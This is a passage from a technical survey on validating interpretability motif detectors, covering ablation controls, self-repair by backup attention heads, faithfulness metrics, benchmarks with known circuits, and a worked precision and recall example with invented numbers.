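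Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained but made part of the dictionary random. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's answers, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the versions that came closest to the fully trained scores let each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This allows more learning than the 0.8 limit might suggest, because a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point.

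The same team built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained 71% of the variance, so a dictionary can reproduce activations well without finding the features that produced them.

Stricter checks separate trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores on a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the dictionary was retrained from another seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in a model's raw dimensions, without a dictionary. None of 175 candidates reached its cut-off in random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in a random version of Mistral.

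### Ablation against matched parts

The second test needs a fair comparison. Li and Subramani matched the random parts in number and type, and researchers can also match the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of an image model with making a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the block computed.

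Even a large, well-controlled effect may come from a part that the model needs for everything. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block was the only MLP block whose removal alone seriously damaged performance on the indirect object task. But removing it disrupts the model's behaviour in general, so the damage doesn't show that the block is a key part of the circuit. The specificity gap described earlier reveals when an effect is this general.

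### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also make an important part look useless. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small in 2022, the logit gap fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Four of these backups resembled name movers, but the rest behaved differently in the intact model, where one copied the repeated name. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages the model to develop spares.

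*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. The study removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP blocks that normally suppress the leading answer and now suppressed it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a similar effect among attention heads. Two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object task, because they attend less to a name that the model is no longer about to predict.

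Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in what the head itself adds to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Ablation would measure less than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss. Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so this step amplifies what remains.

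### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the problem into a way of detecting backups. They remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$, such as the name movers. The score for head $u$ is how much its effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

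Here $z_M$ is the logits after removing the parts in $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the average size of a change. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one has an effect only when the other is already gone, so this redundancy shows up only in the first term.

In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether general damage explained the result, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much. The figure then fell to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

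They also tested whether the detected heads do the repairing. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so the heads could not respond. The logit gap shrank by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

Whether backups "wake up" at all is now in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the team varied its strength $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal value and −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution of a later part $r$ was roughly a straight line:

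$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A part with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which supports the answer more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that ablation acts through a relationship already at work in the intact model rather than activating a spare part.

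A straight line over a short range can't rule out other smooth curves, as the team acknowledges, but it is evidence against a mechanism that turns on only when something breaks. Gong and colleagues' measurements also suggest a gradual change. The documented backups added 0.57 to the logit gap before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards.

Self-repair may not have a single explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Increased contributions from other components accounted for 0.51 of this, and normalisation and weaker copy suppression accounted for the rest. Whatever the explanation, a small ablation effect isn't enough to reject a motif detector's match. Researchers should also remove likely substitutes, or hold later components at their normal values.

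### Patching the claimed role

A large ablation effect shows that a head matters, but not what it does. If a detector labels a head a name mover, a researcher can test the label by copying the head's output from a prompt whose answer is "Anna" into one whose answer is "Mary". If the head copies names, the logit for "Anna" should rise. If it only helps the model recognise that a name comes next, "Mary" may become less likely, but "Anna" will gain nothing over other names.

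Some labels in the best-known circuit still lack such tests. Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to check whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices detect matching tokens, or whether their OV matrices copy positions.

### New inputs, seeds and families

A detector tends to look good on the prompts it was tuned on. Li and Subramani therefore measured accuracy on 200 prompts per task that they had not used to extract the circuits. New prompts from the same template are still an easy test. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses a harder test, running the indirect object circuit on prompts that also repeat the correct name. The circuit's supposed rule is to discard repeated names and output the remaining one, so the rule gives no answer when both names are repeated.

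A detector that relies on a language model may also report a published circuit from memory instead of finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 lists heads of the indirect object circuit and their roles. Such detectors therefore need to be tested on circuits that nobody has published.

Results often weaken beyond the original example. Gong and colleagues compared their growth score with measured repair in 12 cases, including induction and duplicate-token heads. The two rankings correlated positively in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads they selected improved a circuit more than adding random heads, but it beat adding the model's next-best induction heads in only five.

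The parts that play the same role can differ in number and position between models. Ahmad and colleagues' core was a single neuron in layer 18 of Llama but a pair of neurons in layers 28 and 33 of Gemma.

### Fragile scores and statistical tests

Most of these tests produce a number, which depends on choices that can look unimportant. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that small changes in how they ablated the rest of the model, such as what they replaced the removed values with, greatly changed how faithful a circuit appeared. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

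Ahmad and colleagues' scale helps explain why. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its opposite, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which is on the opposite side of neutral from normal and twice as far from neutral as a full swap. The false statement gets a dose of +2, which doubles its normal signal. Only setting the activation to the midpoint, 4, removes the distinction from both. The dataset average may be near the midpoint for most neurons, but it will differ from the midpoint of many individual pairs.

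A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while missing parts. A simpler version of the indirect object circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.10 of the model's logit gap of 3.56, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues checked for missing parts by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model and comparing the results. Random removals showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete but did not reveal a problem with the full one. The targeted search mentioned earlier found removals that made the full circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09.

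*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) proposes formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. The more lenient versions compare the circuit with random ones. Of the six circuits tested, those built into a model met the ideal criteria, while those that researchers had found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Most random circuits of the same size can't do the task at all, so outperforming them is easy. A detector should also have to distinguish the motif from close variants of it.

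### Models with a known answer

All these checks are indirect, because nobody knows the complete circuit of an ordinary trained model. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) avoids this problem by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights, so the researcher knows what every part does. But these weights are much tidier than those of a trained model, so a detector that works on compiled models may fail on trained ones.

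InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a collection of models trained with ordinary gradient descent but forced to follow a chosen circuit. During training, replacing an intermediate value in the circuit with its value from another input must change the output as it would in the chosen algorithm, and replacing anything outside the circuit must have no effect. One of the models is trained to contain a version of the indirect object circuit.

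The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on a wider range of models and tasks. One track scores how well methods find circuits, and the other scores how well they locate a variable in the activations. Methods based on attribution or on learning which edges to keep were best at finding circuits. A supervised method was best at locating variables, and features from sparse dictionaries did no better than ordinary neurons at this task. Entrants in a shared task later that year improved the circuit scores, partly by combining methods. The true circuit is unknown for most of MIB's models, so the benchmark has to rely on faithfulness.

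These projects have taught researchers a good deal about circuit finders, including how much ACDC depends on its settings. But a motif detector has to classify each part by type, whereas a circuit finder only has to identify which parts matter for a task. No one seems to have published false positive and miss rates for a motif detector on compiled or planted circuits.

Gong and colleagues' test on backup heads comes closest to checking a detector against known answers, though those answers came from an earlier analysis. The test also shows that the choice of measure matters when a motif is rare. Only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups. The ranking score was high, at 0.94, but average precision, which falls when wrong heads rank near the top, was 0.56.

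### An illustrative report for a detector

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher builds 20 models with 50 heads each and plants 40 induction heads, two per model. Half use the classic design and half the pointer-based one. The models also contain 40 duplicate-token heads as near-copies. The researcher sets the detector's cut-off on a separate set of models, then runs the detector on these 20.

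| Type of head | Number planted or present | Labelled "induction" |
|---|---|---|
| Classic induction | 20 | 19 |
| Pointer-based induction | 20 | 13 |
| Duplicate-token | 40 | 14 |
| Other | 920 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

Precision is the share of labels that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{19+13}{50} = 64\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{19+13}{40} = 80\%$$

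With only 40 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 65% to 90%, and it could be wider because heads in the same model aren't independent. The separate rows are more useful than the totals. The detector finds 95% of the classic heads but only 65% of the pointer-based ones, and it mislabels 35% of the duplicate-token heads but hardly any others. Without near-copies in the test, the measured precision would have been 32 out of 36, or 89%.

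Precision also depends on how common the motif is. The detector wrongly labels 18 of the 960 heads that aren't induction heads, or 1.9%. Suppose it has the same error rates on a real model with 1,000 heads, of which 10 perform induction. It would find 8 of the 10 and wrongly label about 19 others, so only 30% of its labels would be right.
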